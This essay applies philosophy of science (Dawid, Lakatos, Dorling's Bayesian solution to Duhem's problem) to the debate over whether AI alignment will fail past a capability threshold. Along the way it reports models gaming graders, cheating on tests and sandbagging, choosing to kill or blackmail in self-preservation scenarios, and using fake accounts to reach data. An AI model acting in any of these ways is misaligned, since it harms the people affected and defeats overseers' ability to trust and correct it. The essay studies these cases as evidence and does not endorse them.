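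A good record in the field makes a large difference. If similar theories had usually succeeded, the scientists might have started out 70% confident that the theory had no rivals. The search would then have raised their credence in the theory only from 0.66 to 0.76, so most of the final confidence would have come from the record.

Menon (2018) raises a similar objection in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, that the theorem can't guarantee more than a negligible increase in credence. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that a significant increase needs only starting credences that are plausible in a successful research field. That is a fair defence of particle physics, but it doesn't help a field without a record of success.

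van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, makes the more basic objection that the proof begs the question, because it assumes that a theory's probability depends on how many rivals it has. Somebody who accepts only empirical evidence has no reason to grant this. He is right that the proof won't convert such a person, but the assumption is plausible for anyone who thinks scientists sometimes pick the wrong theory. His counterexample is less successful. It has ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply a background claim. He argues that ruling out one of the five should lower the credence in the other four, because it makes the background claim less likely. But this counts the elimination twice. Under Bayes's rule, the probability of each of the nine remaining hypotheses rises from 0.10 to 0.11.

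In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016) objects that a theory lacks alternatives only under certain assumptions, which may be wrong. String theorists call their theory the only game in town, but supporters of its rival, loop quantum gravity, start from different assumptions and say the same about their own theory. He adds that string theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a class of new particles, which it didn't. He thinks this should have lowered their confidence dramatically, yet the prominent string theorist Joe Polchinski put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%.

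### How the sharp left turn does on these tests

The sharp left turn has alternatives, such as Garriga-Alonso's theory that good goals have an attractor too. A similar argument for pessimism, about solutions instead of theories, is weak. Nobody has found a plan for aligning a superintelligence that satisfies the pessimists, but a fruitless search is good evidence only if many capable people have searched, and by Soares's own account hardly anyone has. The lack of a plan also shows only that nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, not that alignment will fail without a guarantee.

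It is hard to say which theories count as similar. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor predicted that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly. Soares can point to his 2022 prediction that alignment would seem to improve before the turn. One successful prediction is a short track record, especially since optimists also expected improvement. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger say that philosophical theories gain little support from the no-alternatives argument because they have no record of empirical testing. General theories of how superintelligent minds will behave also lack such a record.

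The hypothesis does best on explanatory reach. Researchers developed many of its ideas by thinking about superintelligence, and the same ideas help explain why chatbots flatter users, cheat on coding tasks and behave differently when they suspect a test. But Dawid warns that such connections may come from something more general than the theory itself. An obvious candidate is Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, which explains flattery and cheating without assuming a critical threshold.

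The hypothesis has at most one of Dawid's three kinds of support, and he thinks one is not enough. It could still be true, but its supporters can't claim the kind of confidence physicists had in the Higgs mechanism.

### Where the credence comes from

Supporters of the hypothesis rely mainly on an analogy with human evolution, an argument about what almost any ambitious agent would want, and a general view of intelligence. In the analogy, natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced humans, whose abilities suddenly took off and who use contraception. Soares expects training similarly to produce very capable systems that pursue aims their trainers didn't intend.

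Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. In other species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. Human culture lets each generation pass on some of its learning, and brains learn far faster than genes change. Pope estimates that a brain makes over a billion small adjustments in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't discard a model's learning in this way, so they can't get a comparable speedup by starting to keep it. Pope also doesn't think that modern people's indifference to how many descendants they have shows how a trained system behaves in a new setting, because each person is a new brain that learns from new experiences. He compares evolution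 to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers can learn nothing from those explosions.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if human abilities had grown gradually and people had mostly tried to maximise their descendants, everyone would find that reassuring, so what actually happened must be some evidence the other way. Pope answers in the comments that culture would have produced the leap in human abilities whether or not there is a general tendency towards such leaps, which would make the likelihood ratio about 1. Both points are sound, and the disagreement is about how sure to be of Pope's explanation. Someone who thinks the leap had an 80% chance of happening without a general tendency, and was nearly certain with one, gets a ratio of 1.25. That raises their credence in the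 general tendency from, say, 0.5 to 0.56. The analogy is therefore some evidence, but far too little to support near-certainty.

Mowshowitz also argues that AIs that do AI research would resemble humans who pass on culture. Pope accepts that such AIs could bring very fast progress, though he expects alignment methods to mostly keep working. METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by late 2026, so the case that capability could rise rapidly no longer depends on the analogy, though this leaves open whether alignment would keep up.

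The argument about instrumental subgoals begins with the observation that energy, money and staying switched on are useful for almost any aim. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, trace the idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The argument is persuasive even without an experiment on a superintelligence, because it follows from what it means to pursue a goal effectively. However, it applies only to a system that pursues some unintended goal very hard. It helps explain why such a system would be dangerous, but gives little reason to think that training will produce one.

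That reason has to come from the general view of intelligence, which is Soares's claim that there is a strong attractor for competence but none for good goals. The part about competence has some support, since one training method gives models skill in many subjects, though unevenly. The part about goals is disputed. Experiments in which models follow their graders suggest that training can instil the wrong aim, but they don't show that safety training will fail to correct it, or that the failure will appear only above a threshold.

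Barnett and colleagues say that predictions about superintelligence are credible only if they follow from a theory supported by evidence. This condition is reasonable, and it applies to all three sources. The prediction of the Sun's death meets it easily. The sharp left turn meets it only in part, because the evidence that training can miss its target is much stronger than the evidence for the claim about a threshold.

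Optimists have to meet the same condition when they predict that alignment will last. Barnett and colleagues appeal to the theory that people make technology safer by trial and error, as they did with cars, planes and electricity. Plenty of evidence supports this theory, but all of it comes from technologies that can't understand or resist the people repairing them. Nobody has tested their other theory, that training an AI resembles raising a child, on a mind much more capable than its teachers.

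To get better evidence, Pope suggests that researchers pick an alignment technique and a recent advance in capabilities at random, and check whether the advance makes the technique less effective. If techniques kept working through many such advances, including large ones, a tested theory would support his prediction. If they kept failing as models became more capable, a tested theory would support Soares's prediction instead.

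### A risk that science might not see

Kovarik and colleagues ask whether a theoretical model could do what experiments can't. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, which they call the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. They take no position on whether it is true. Unlike the sharp left turn, the hypothesis concerns what would happen if an AI had unlimited power. It doesn't predict whether anyone will build such an AI or when its alignment would fail. But it covers a step that many arguments for catastrophe depend on.

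They explain their method with a rocket. Suppose Alice has aimed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stays still can't test Bob's argument, however precise it is. A crude model in which the Moon moves at least might. In the same way, they take a standard argument for extinction and work out what a model would have to include to test it:

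- **Human concerns that are hard to define.** A game with one button for "help" and another for "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying what people want.
- **A world the AI can take apart.** The argument says that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would use its surroundings as raw material, so these can't be fixed scenery.
- **The possibility of human extinction.** A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash doesn't have an outcome of this kind.
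- **Ways around restrictions.** The AI might persuade people to act for it, copy itself, break the physical barriers or do something its designers never thought of. The model has to allow at least one of these.

The model's designers must also have tried to represent reality. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find a strategy for each goal and show that it is close to the best. The real world meets every condition except this last one, which simple games often meet while failing several others. Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complex for anyone to analyse. Experiments might require building ever more powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis were true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

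This conclusion can explain why scientists might lack proof of a real danger, but it isn't evidence of danger, because the question could be just as hard to settle if the risk were imaginary. It is also tentative, because Kovarik and colleagues show that some simple models leave out something important, but not that every adequate model must be too hard to use. They note that a model nobody can solve exactly may still be useful for experiments, and that researchers might split the question into smaller parts. Climate scientists studying nuclear war, for example, can't test the whole chain of events, but they can study how soot behaves and say which links they understand least.

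### When the starting credence decides

When likelihood ratios are close to 1, people who start with different credences will keep disagreeing, even if they share all their evidence and reason perfectly. The dispute is then about which credences they should have started with.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger suggest taking starting credences from similar past cases. For AI, the result depends on which cases count as similar. Most new technologies have become safer with use, which favours optimism, but humans have displaced many less intelligent species, which favours pessimism. AI resembles both cases in some ways and differs from both in others, so neither comparison is decisive. A person might reasonably assign 10% or 60% to the claim that alignment will fail above a capability threshold.

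A figure close to 0 or 100% is much harder to defend, because the argument for it may be wrong. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that makes failure 99% likely if it is sound, and would otherwise put the chance at 30%. If they are 80% sure that the argument is sound, their credence in failure should be about 85%. To reach 95%, they would have to be 94% sure of the argument. An optimist whose argument makes failure 1% likely has the same problem. If they would also put the chance at 30% without their argument, and are 80% sure that it is sound, their credence in failure should be about 7%. To get down to 2%, they would have to be 97% sure of the argument.

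Physicists can be that sure of an argument about the Sun because many observations could have exposed a mistake in it. Arguments about superintelligence have been checked this way much less. A proponent who is nearly certain of the sharp left turn is therefore in a similar position to Polchinski, and so is a critic who gives it almost no chance.

### Credence and precaution

Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas a poor basis for both understanding reality and guiding policy. These are different criticisms because, as with the lorry at the frozen lake, a precaution can be worthwhile even if disaster is unlikely. How likely disaster must be to justify a precaution depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how much of the danger it removes.

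Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of disaster. If it requires giving up 1% of what a disaster would destroy, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster is above 2%. Someone who puts that probability at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% should both support the measure, and they don't need to settle their argument about evolution first. If it requires giving up 20%, the probability has to be above 40%, so only the second person should support it. High credence is therefore unnecessary for precautions that require giving up fairly little, such as better testing, but it can matter a great deal in the case for a long worldwide halt to AI development. Anyone who supports a halt because disaster is nearly certain has to defend the near-certainty or show that a halt would be worthwhile at a lower probability.

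Believing that something is safe is also different from relying on it. Rovelli remarks that no sensible person would entrust her life to a prediction of string theory, and this holds even for someone who thinks the theory is probably right. He gives medicine as the clearest case of a field that succeeded by checking whether its remedies worked. A regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug even if she expects it to work. Similarly, a developer can think that alignment will probably hold above the threshold and still decline to stake everyone's safety on it.

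## Lakatos's hard core and the question of ad hoc defence

A prediction rarely follows from a single claim. Suppose someone believes that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and so predicts that a particular model will act against its developers. They are also assuming that the model is above the critical threshold and that people would notice if it misbehaved. If the model appears to behave well, at least one of these beliefs is wrong, but the observation doesn't show which. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it early in the twentieth century.

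Someone who gives the deferral reply gives up the belief that the model is above the threshold, and that belief may well be the mistaken one. But they could give the same reply about every well-behaved model, and critics would then call it ad hoc, meaning that its only purpose is to save the theory from an awkward result.

### When protecting a theory is legitimate

In the 1970 essay collection *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Imre Lakatos argued that scientists protect their theories all the time and are often right to do so. He imagined a physicist before Einstein who uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. When the planet strays from that path, the physicist keeps the theory and suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one. Astronomers spend three years building a bigger telescope and find nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of dust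 hides the unseen planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Newton's followers would have celebrated the discovery of the planet, the cloud or the field as a great victory. Since nobody finds any of them, he proposes another explanation or people forget the matter.

Popper asked what would persuade a psychoanalyst that psychoanalysis was false, and Lakatos asked in return what would persuade a Newtonian that Newton's theory was false.

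He therefore judged whole research programmes, each of which is a series of theories with a shared hard core. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Newton's followers agreed not to blame these when a prediction failed. They looked for the mistake in the protective belt, which held the other assumptions they needed, such as how many planets there were and how much the atmosphere bends light. This rule doesn't make a programme unscientific. What matters is how its supporters change the belt:

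- A change is theoretically progressive if the new version of the theory predicts some new and unexpected fact.
- It is also empirically progressive if people then find such a fact.
- A change that isn't both is degenerating.

A fact counts as new only if earlier knowledge made it improbable or impossible. Someone who has seen one white swan and announces that all swans are white has made no progress in this sense, because the claim predicts only more white swans.

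Lakatos gave research programmes time to succeed. He wanted every change to a programme to predict something, but thought it enough if a prediction succeeded every now and then. Newton's theory faced many contrary observations when it first appeared, and its supporters turned them into successes one after another. Lakatos thought that a rival should replace a programme only if it explains the programme's successes and predicts more, and that people should shelter young programmes from established rivals for a while.

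But Lakatos's leniency applies to what researchers work on, not what they believe, because by rejecting a programme he means ceasing to work on it. On his account, people may reasonably keep developing the theory behind the sharp left turn while its main prediction is unconfirmed, but this gives them no reason to be 95% sure of it.

Lakatos also distinguished changes planned in advance from those made afterwards to protect a theory. Newton first calculated the orbit of a single point-like planet around a fixed sun. He then let the sun move, added more planets, gave them size, made them spin and let them pull on one another. He knew that the early versions were false and roughly how he would correct them. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxists, who in his view thought up each new assumption after the event it explained, and he asked what new fact Marxism had predicted since 1917. According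 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he had been a Stalinist in Hungary and later wanted a standard that would put Soviet Marxism outside science. That is a reason to be wary of his examples, but people can apply the standard to other cases without sharing his politics.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Nobody can tell a good saving assumption from a bad one by its form alone. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, illustrates this with two planets that astronomers proposed in the nineteenth century. Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the discrepancy, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's predictions, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers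 reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit precisely without it.

Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Neptune and Vulcan. In both cases he kept Newton's laws, added a planet and gave astronomers something to look for, so both hypotheses were theoretically progressive. Astronomers found Neptune but not Vulcan, which was a reasonable hypothesis at first and became a bad one as the evidence for it failed to hold up.

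The false sightings are also a warning that people who know what evidence would support their theory tend to see it. Pessimists and optimists can both make this mistake when they search transcripts for signs of a hostile or a kind mind.

For decades, Mercury's orbit was one of many unsolved difficulties for Newton's theory. Lakatos points out that people regarded it as a refutation only after Einstein had explained it better. Developers deciding whether to build a more capable AI can't wait decades to learn whether an assumption that saves a theory will be confirmed, as Neptune was, or fail, as Vulcan did, so they need a rougher guide that works sooner.

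### The belt around the sharp left turn

The hard core of the pessimists' programme is the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Around it are at least three assumptions that defenders can change when a model behaves well. Each change would be theoretically progressive if it came with a new prediction:

| Assumption in the belt | Change that saves the core | Prediction that would make the change progressive |
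|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold is | It is higher than current models | Restraint will become less reliable once models gain a particular, named ability |
| What kind of system the claim covers | It covers agents that pursue goals, not chatbots | The same model will behave worse as a long-running agent than in conversation |
| How training affects visible behaviour | Training teaches models to look good to whoever checks | Behaviour will get worse where a model expects no check |

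Defenders have made the least progress on saying where the threshold lies. Byrnes comes closest to naming the required ability with open-ended learning, which no model clearly has yet. The prediction about agents has had some success, since models behave less consistently as agents than in conversation. The prediction about checking has the most support, since later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more and more with what they took to be their grader's preferences, though they had no safety training.

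Blaming the tests can also be legitimate. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and Lakatos describes how Prout's supporters blamed impure samples. They then had to find better ways of purifying elements, which meant changing much of the chemistry of their time. Pessimists who say that models behave well because they can tell when they are being tested have a similar obligation to develop tests that models don't recognise.

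### What it costs to change the belt

Lakatos offered no way to calculate how much confidence in a core should fall when its supporters change the belt. Jon Dorling did this with Bayes's rule in 1979, and Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, simplified the calculation. (Lakatos might not have welcomed the help. Hartmann (2024) doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed him.)

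Dorling's example is the Moon, which seemed to be gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and scientists considered it a triumph for the theory. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant the same observations conflicted with the theory. Scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the assumption that other influences, such as friction from the tides, were too small to matter.

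Dorling estimated that a typical scientist had a credence of 0.9 in the theory and 0.6 in this assumption. After the conflict, credence in the theory should have fallen only to 0.897, and credence in the assumption to 0.003. The theory's drop was so small because its rivals mostly did not predict the effect either. Dorling guessed that only about 2% of the credence in rival theories belonged to ones that would have predicted it.

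The same method works for the deferral reply. Suppose a pessimist has a credence of 0.8 in the core. Let q be their credence that a new model has passed some definite level of capability at which, if the core is true, alignment should fail. Suppose also that failure-free results have a probability of 0.1 if the core is true and the model has passed that level, and a probability of 1 otherwise. If the two beliefs are independent at the start, then:

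new odds on the core = old odds × (1 − 0.9q)

If a pessimist's initial credence q that the model has passed the level was 0.3, good results lower it to 0.11 and lower the credence in the core only from 0.8 to about 0.74. This pessimist can reasonably say that the model probably wasn't capable enough, because they already thought so before seeing the results. If q was 0.9, good results lower it only to 0.72, but they lower the credence in the core from 0.8 to about 0.43. A pessimist who was that sure and now says the model wasn't capable enough is protecting the core by rejecting a belief that deserved more trust.

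If q was 0.6, the same credence as in Dorling's example, credence in the core falls from 0.8 to 0.65. That is a much bigger drop than for Newton's theory, because optimists predicted the good behaviour, whereas most of Newton's rivals hadn't predicted what the Moon did. Dorling makes a similar point about Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Marx had to be nearly certain of his other assumptions, or he couldn't have predicted a revolution. Rival theories predicted that living standards would rise, so when they did, his theory lost much of its credibility.

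The pessimist's credence in the core should also fall further each time someone repeats the reply. Suppose a developer releases five models, each more capable than the last. Each time, the pessimist's credence that the new model has passed the threshold, supposing the core is true, is 0.3. Five sets of good results then lower the pessimist's credence in the core from 0.8 to about 0.45. A pessimist whose credence is still 0.8 after all five must have been practically certain each time that the model was below the threshold.

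Moving the threshold afterwards doesn't avoid this penalty. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, explains that under Bayes's rule, the credit a theory with adjustable parts gets depends on the probability it gave the observations, averaged over all the values those parts might have had. In the earlier example with ten equally likely levels, a threshold at level eight makes good results at the first five levels certain, and a threshold at level three rules them out. The average over all ten levels is 0.5, and the theory gets no more credit than that, even if its supporters now insist that they meant level eight.

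Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that calculations like Dorling's don't solve Duhem's problem, because anyone who swaps the starting credences reaches the opposite verdict. She is right about the deferral reply, since someone who starts with credence 0.3 in the core and 0.8 in the model having passed the level ends with 0.11 and 0.74 respectively. The calculation shows whether a person's reaction is consistent with their earlier beliefs, but not whether those beliefs were justified. Gershman likewise notes that a strong prior belief can make it rational to resist contrary evidence, and that the same process can sustain preposterous beliefs.

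Mayo recommends testing the auxiliary assumption separately. She distinguishes positive evidence that an assumption is false from a failure to rule out that it is false. By this standard, the claim that a model is below the threshold needs evidence about what the model can do, and the model's good behaviour does not prove that claim. METR's judgement that the models of mid-2026 were too limited to cause a catastrophe is evidence about capability, and it makes a low q much easier to defend.

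### What MIRI's researchers had written about human values

The best-documented complaint about a retreat is Matthew Barnett's in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, giving people usable judgements about which outcomes are good, and caring about those values itself. He accepts that MIRI's researchers never thought understanding was the problem and always thought that getting an AI to care would be hard. But he argues that they also expected it to be hard to get usable judgements from an AI, or "value identification", and that GPT-4 could already provide them nearly as well as an average person.

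He quotes a good deal of evidence. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a wish to get someone's mother out of a burning building goes wrong because it omits most of what the wisher wants, such as her being unharmed. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room, pretty realistic for a fictional picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, generally does what people mean.

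Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thought the complexity of human wishes mattered because developers have to get something equally complicated into an AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but they wouldn't make it work. He conceded that MIRI hadn't expected GPT-4, and said this was why nobody there had explained in advance how such a model would fit their views. Barnett replied that he had never accused them of thinking that a superintelligence wouldn't understand people.

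On the difference between knowing and caring, the documents support MIRI. Barnett himself quotes its 2017 technical agenda, which warns that it isn't enough for a system to be able to work out the intended goals, because its makers must also build it to pursue them. Yudkowsky even undersold his case, since Soares had given an advance explanation of sorts in June 2022, nine months before GPT-4 came out, when he dismissed good answers to moral questions as evidence. But GPT-3 had been available since 2020, so Soares wasn't very far ahead of the evidence.

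The documents support Barnett on value identification. The 2017 agenda calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's intentions in full in machine-readable form, and treats learning them as a research problem. Another page from the period says critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for a function that would output what people truly value. GPT-4 isn't quite such a function, because it judges verbal descriptions rather than complete physical descriptions of the universe. Even so, MIRI's researchers clearly regarded value identification as more than a formality.

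How much GPT-4 should have changed the minds of MIRI's researchers depends on how much of the difficulty they had attributed to value identification. Suppose a pessimist in 2017 gave developers a 30% chance of failing at value identification and, separately, a 70% chance of failing to make an AI care. The chance of at least one failure was then 79%. If GPT-4 had solved value identification completely, the chance would have fallen to 70%. If the pessimist had put the chance of failing at value identification at only 1%, the total would have fallen only from 70.3% to 70%. MIRI's researchers seem to have published no such figures. They wrote a lot about value identification, so a small but noticeable shift towards optimism seems right, which is roughly what Barnett asked for.

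Commenters also disagreed about whether GPT-4's judgements are useful for alignment. One suggested that a very short program can now point to human values by asking GPT what is good. Another replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody thinks solves part of the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would know little about the decision and would be slower and less intelligent than the AI asking for advice, whereas a language model built into the AI would have the same knowledge as the AI.

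Another objection was that better models make every goal easier to specify, including bad ones, so what matters is whether good goals become easier to specify relative to bad ones. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks GPT-4 showed that alignment is easy, but Barnett hadn't claimed that.

One commenter asked how anybody knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. This is a good question because the defence "it knows but doesn't care" may be ad hoc. It protects the hard core however many good answers a model gives, so its defenders need to say what such a model would do differently from one that cares.

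The simulated attacks now give a partial answer. MIRI's distinction predicts that some models will correctly identify a harm and cause it anyway, and Claude Mythos 5 often did so in these attacks. This behaviour also supports Barnett, because the model did identify the harm, and it isn't decisive evidence for the hard core, because imperfect training could also explain it.

### What else the pessimists predicted

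MIRI's researchers were plainly wrong about when AI would learn to use language. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. By late 2026, language models had understood English sentences for years but still struggled to run a shop. His colleague Rob Bensinger said the two of them hadn't expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at science in general, and that this changed some of their views about AI.

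This mistake does little direct damage to the core. If few of their opponents foresaw GPT-4 either, the case resembles that of the Moon, where rival theories did equally badly. But it does affect the protective belt. Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers thought value identification was hard partly because they expected AI to understand language too late for this to help with alignment. Instead, developers have had several years to study models that talk fluently and can't take over the world. A pessimist whose forecast of disaster assumed no such period should revise it.

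Soares correctly predicted that alignment would seem to improve before the sharp left turn, but this counts for little by Lakatos's standard because optimists expected the same.

Bostrom did better in 2014 when he suggested that an AI might deliberately do badly on some tests. This was a surprising thing to predict of a computer program, and Lakatos wanted surprising predictions. An early Claude Mythos model partly bore Bostrom out when it submitted a deliberately worse solution, though it was hiding its cheating rather than a plan to seize power.

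This success is awkward for anyone who relies on the deferral reply, because it is hard to call a model too weak to deceive its testers when it manages what they see.

### The optimists' belt

Optimists also have a hard core, roughly that alignment keeps pace with capability. When a model behaves badly, they can protect this core by saying that the test was contrived, that the behaviour is rare or that developers will soon patch it. Any of these claims may be true, and optimists are as entitled to a protective belt as pessimists are, with the same drawbacks.

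Suppose an optimist has a credence of 0.8 in this core, and that bad behaviour has a probability of 0.1 if the core is true and the setting resembles real use, and 1 otherwise. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical scenarios, models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. An optimist might have had a credence of only 0.3 that this setting resembled real use. Credence in the core then falls to about 0.74, and blaming the test is reasonable. But other chatbots reinforced users' delusions in ordinary conversations. If the optimist's credence that this setting was realistic is 0.9, credence in the core falls to about 0.43. That fall is too large if occasional failures are likely even when training is basically working. If the probability of such a failure was 0.5 instead of 0.1, credence in the core falls only to 0.69. Optimists who make this adjustment should say how many failures would be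 too many.

Calling misbehaviour rare is a prediction about its rate, which depends on what people count. Claude's break-ins were extremely rare as a share of all the transcripts Anthropic searched, but Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of the UK AI Security Institute's runs, where it had internet access. Optimists should say in advance which rate they mean.

The claim that developers will soon patch a fault is more promising, because it implies that the fault will stay fixed in later models and in situations the developers didn't train for. Anthropic has nearly eliminated blackmail in its tests, which is a success as far as the tests go. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a setback, since its predecessor had been significantly better aligned than the model before it. If a fault disappears only when models recognise a test, the patch has failed, even though the test scores look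 the same as if it had worked.

Barnett deserves credit for making predictions that could fail. In 2023 he expected that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, and he offered to bet on it. He also didn't expect AIs of the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or any similar task. The first prediction has held up fairly well. The second looks weaker now that Mythos 5 has used fake accounts against a real software developer just to retrieve a piece of data. Soares had used a broom filling a cauldron to illustrate a machine that goes to extreme lengths to complete its task, and Mythos 5's behaviour is a recognisable example. But Mythos 5 was a 2026 model, and ordinary chatbots still don't go to such lengths.

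Most optimistic forecasts are less bold than Barnett's. If someone predicts that the next chatbot will be as polite and helpful as the last, and it is, the result is only one more confirming instance. Garriga-Alonso's theory that training has an attractor for good goals could support a bolder prediction. If it is right, a little safety training should stop the later versions of o3 from breaking promises to please their grader, and they should keep their promises even on unfamiliar tasks where the grader rewards dishonesty. Soares's theory implies that the promise-breaking will often return on such tasks, and more often in more capable models. Researchers could test these predictions on models that nobody thinks are near the critical threshold.
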